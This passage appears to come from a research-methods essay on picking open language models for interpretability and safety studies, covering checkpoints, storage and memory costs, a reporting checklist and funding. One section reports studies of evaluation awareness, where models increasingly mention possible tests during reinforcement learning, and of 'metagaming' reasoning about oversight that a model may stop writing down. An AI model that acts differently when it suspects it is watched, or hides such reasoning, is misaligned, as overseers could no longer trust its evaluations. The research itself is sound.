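| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
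| After reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The last rise in the 32B model is larger than chance would usually produce, even if the three answers to each prompt are counted as one. The last rise in the 7B model could be chance even if all 3,000 answers are counted separately, which is a reason to pay for the larger model. The two studies also found different effects of preference training, which barely changed the 32B model's rate on the honesty prompts but cut it sharply on the harmful requests. The studies used different prompts and gave the judge different instructions, so anyone reporting the effect has to say which prompts were used.

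Heidari and colleagues used probes to show that the base model's activations already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, and the direction hardly changed afterwards (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages). So in the 32B model, reinforcement learning may have made the model readier to mention a test rather than better at recognising one. That reading depends on a weak probe, which the researchers built from only 16 pairs of prompts and tested on real conversations against benchmark questions, which differ in topic as well as in purpose. On individual prompts, the probe's score hardly correlated with what the model wrote.

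Measuring mentions alone isn't safe either. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or scoring outside the scenario it is given. It recommends studying this throughout training because a model may stop writing it down. The team should measure both, using pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in how much they look like a test. It should also compare answers of similar length, since longer reasoning gives a model more room to mention a test.

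The training data supply part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the fine-tuning and preference data. They found that 21% of the fine-tuning answers, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned a test. In the preference data, 8% of the chosen answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. The names of the datasets they searched end in "7B", while their reinforcement-learning results come from a 32B model, so anyone building on the explanation should confirm that Ai2 trained both sizes on the same examples. Ai2 hasn't published the text that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, so nobody outside Ai2 can trace that stage in the same way.

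The rejected alternative is to run reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, as in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). The researchers saved 20 checkpoints per run for their Qwen2.5 1.5B models, one every 50 steps, and ten each for a 7B Qwen and an 8B Llama. A team doing this would have every transcript and could repeat the run with other seeds. But Alibaba's undisclosed post-training may already have taught a Qwen chat model to expect tests, and few universities could train for as long as Ai2 did. The extra reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000 GPU-hours by itself.

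If Olmo's rate of mentioning a possible test on the new prompts stayed flat through reinforcement learning, while a short run on Qwen raised it, the Qwen run would be better to study. Otherwise, the strongest claim is "During Ai2's reinforcement learning of Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the share of answers that mention a possible test rose from X% to Y% on these prompts." Ai2 trained the model once, so the claim can't extend to reinforcement learning in general.

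### What the files and the memory cost

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes.

| Parameters | Weights | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 275M | 0.55 GB | 55 GB |
| 2.7B | 5.4 GB | 540 GB |
| 7B | 14 GB | 1.4 TB |
| 32B | 64 GB | 6.4 TB |
| 375B | 750 GB | 75 TB |

If the 1,707 checkpoints that Ai2 released for Olmicro were spread evenly across the five model sizes, they would take about 3.8 TB. The total is probably higher, because Ai2 trained the larger models on more text, but it can't exceed 9.2 TB, the size of 1,707 copies of the largest model (2.7B). The checkpoints for all five models therefore take about as much disk space as 60 to 145 checkpoints of one 32B model. Checkpoints for resuming training are larger, because the training software also saves running averages for every parameter. At 32 bits per number, a 32B checkpoint grows from 64 GB to about 384 GB.

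A team can save disk space by downloading one checkpoint, testing it and deleting it before downloading the next. The ten reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk tested would then need 64 GB of disk instead of 640 GB. Memory limits are harder to avoid because the whole model has to fit in memory while it runs. Stoltz and colleagues estimate that a common consumer graphics card, with 8 to 12 GB, holds 2 to 3 billion parameters at 32-bit precision, or 16 to 24 billion at 4-bit. University computing clusters often have machines with 128 to 512 GB of ordinary memory, and a few have a terabyte. A 32B model fits on most of those machines, though it runs slowly without GPUs. A 375B model fits on most of them only after compression to 4 bits, which reduces it to 188 GB but may change the activations that the team wants to study.

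Saved activations can take more space than the model itself. Saving the activations from every layer of Qwen3-8B for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens takes about 295 GB. The company building the probe may need only the last token at one layer, which takes 82 MB.

### When a second model is worth its cost

Before running a second model, a team should write down the sentence it would publish if the two models disagreed. If it would publish the same sentence after testing only the first model, the second isn't worth running.

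Testing the company's probe on another model family adds little unless the company plans to switch. The same effort is better spent testing it on the next fine-tuned version of the assistant, where it is most likely to fail. For the study of facts, a second model size is valuable because the number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact seems to fall as models grow. The second size needn't be the largest, and three runs of the 2.7B Olmicro would cost more than 100 times as much as three of the 275M model.

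For evaluation awareness, adding Qwen3-32B would show whether another model mentions tests as often, but not whether reinforcement learning is responsible, because Alibaba hasn't published the model's checkpoints from that stage. Other fully open models with reinforcement-learning checkpoints would be more useful. K2 Horizon might work, if its published checkpoints cover that stage.

Using a second model is also a low-effort safeguard when the method is new. The researchers who tested safety monitors did most of their work on Gemma and repeated only the main results on Qwen3-32B. This supports a claim about two chat models with much less than twice the work.

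### Starting small or starting with the strongest model

In January 2026 Stoltz and colleagues advised social scientists to "start small, start open, and validate". They recommend the smallest model that performs well on a test built for the task, partly to save energy. Safety researchers often begin instead with the most capable model their hardware can run.

Part of the difference comes from what the model is for. A social scientist who sorts political speeches by theme uses the model as an instrument and can check its output against human labels. If a 3B model's output matches the labels, it doesn't matter what a larger one would do. An interpretability researcher studies the model itself, and a small model can give the right answers by a method that stronger models don't use.

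Starting with the smallest model is still the better way to save compute. Suppose a behavioural test takes one unit of compute per billion parameters, and a team wants the smallest model that shows a behaviour out of a 3B, a 7B and a 32B. Working upwards takes 3 units if the 3B model shows it and 42 if only the 32B does. Working downwards takes 42 and 39 units in the same two cases. Working upwards therefore saves 39 units in the first case and uses only 3 more in the second.

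The 3B model may pass the behavioural test by using a shortcut, and the team could then spend months describing the shortcut instead of the ability. A sensible compromise is to start with the 3B model, then run the same test once on the strongest model available before looking at any activations. If the two models fail on different kinds of question, they may be solving the task differently, and the stronger one is the safer subject for a claim about the ability.

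It makes sense to start with the strongest model when nobody knows whether the behaviour exists in any downloadable model. Finding it clearly in a 32B model establishes that it exists, whereas failing to find it in a 3B model is only weak evidence that larger models lack it.

The advice to "start open" generalizes less well. It would be wrong for the company's probe if "open" means fully open. Stoltz and colleagues use "open" more loosely and call open-weight models "a good start".

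### What to report

In the checklist in the appendix to Michaelov and colleagues' paper, authors state whether their study makes general claims about a model, whether readers can obtain the same stable model, and whether enough is known about it to support the claims. They answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. Authors who claim only that some system did something once can answer no to the first question and skip the rest. The first three items in the list below come from those questions, and the others cover what interpretability work also needs.

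1. The claim in one sentence, and whether it covers this file, this family or language models in general.
2. A link to the exact version, the download date, the precision, the chat template, the hardware and software, and where a copy is kept.
3. Each file that the claim depends on, such as a checkpoint or dataset, and whether the team opened it or only saw it listed.
4. The model's score on the behaviour itself, the score from guessing, the number of independent trials, and whether the model wrote out its reasoning.
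5. How the team checked for memorised test items, and which other models wrote parts of the training text.
6. The strongest rejected model, the reason for rejecting it, and the result that would have reversed the choice.
7. The number of separate training runs behind each claim.
8. GPU-hours and storage, so that others can budget for a repeat.

For the study of evaluation awareness, the third item would list the reinforcement-learning checkpoints as opened and the text from that stage as unpublished. A reader could then see why the study reports when evaluation awareness rose but not what caused the rise.

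The study of facts could meet even the checklist's requirement for enough information to rule out confounds, because the team would train the models itself. Michaelov and colleagues also suggest that conferences make the checklist part of submission, and that reviewers may reject papers whose conclusions go beyond what the models can support.

### Signs of a poorly chosen model

A reviewer can spot many problems without rerunning anything.

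- The title refers to "language models", but every experiment used one file.
- The paper explains how a mechanism "emerged", but the team had only the final weights.
- The authors chose Olmo or Pythia for its transparency but never opened the data or an intermediate checkpoint. They may have given up capability and gained nothing.
- The authors chose Qwen because people use it, but the claim is about models in general and they tested no other family.
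- The only evidence of ability is a leaderboard score, often one earned with long written reasoning, while the patching experiments used immediate answers.
- A probe's ranking score appears without a false-alarm rate on ordinary text.
- Counts from one corpus explain the behaviour of a model that the developer trained on another.

Reviewers can also ask for the wrong models. Michaelov and colleagues note that ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Similar restraint would help with downloadable models, because adding a larger one is expensive and is a fair request only if it could overturn the paper's claim.

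### Dividing effort between the two kinds of model

A research group can choose a model for each study based on the study's claim, then check how many studies use each model. If six people all choose Qwen, the group should ask which of their findings most needs an explanation and have one or two of them study that finding in Olmo. Research on evaluation awareness developed roughly this way. Researchers saw it in many models, then used Olmo's checkpoints to find the training stages at which mentions of it rose and fell.

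Funders should favour fully open models more than the average researcher does. Google and Alibaba already pay for autoencoders for their own models, and a laboratory with one good GPU can study a small Qwen model without a large grant. But no company has a strong commercial reason to repeat a training run with ten seeds or to build a full set of autoencoders for Olmo 3. Ai2 develops fully open models, but its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) also credits open-weight models with giving people more choice and lowering the barriers to new scientific tools.

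At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, ten extra runs of Olmicro 275M would cost about $10,000, and ten runs of the 2.7B model would cost about $1.1 million. Most laboratories could not afford the larger set, but a national funder could, and every group studying how mechanisms form could use the results.

As a starting point, a funder might spend half its computing budget on shared resources for fully open models and half on studies that choose their own models, though no evidence establishes that ratio. A funder who expects dangerous systems within two or three years should put more into monitors for the models people use now, most of which are not fully open, while one who expects a longer wait should put more into repeat runs. Both should revisit the split whenever the capability gap between fully open and weight-only models changes. If a fully open model came within a few points of the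 best weight-only one, the main remaining reason to fund work on weight-only models would be the products companies have already built on them.
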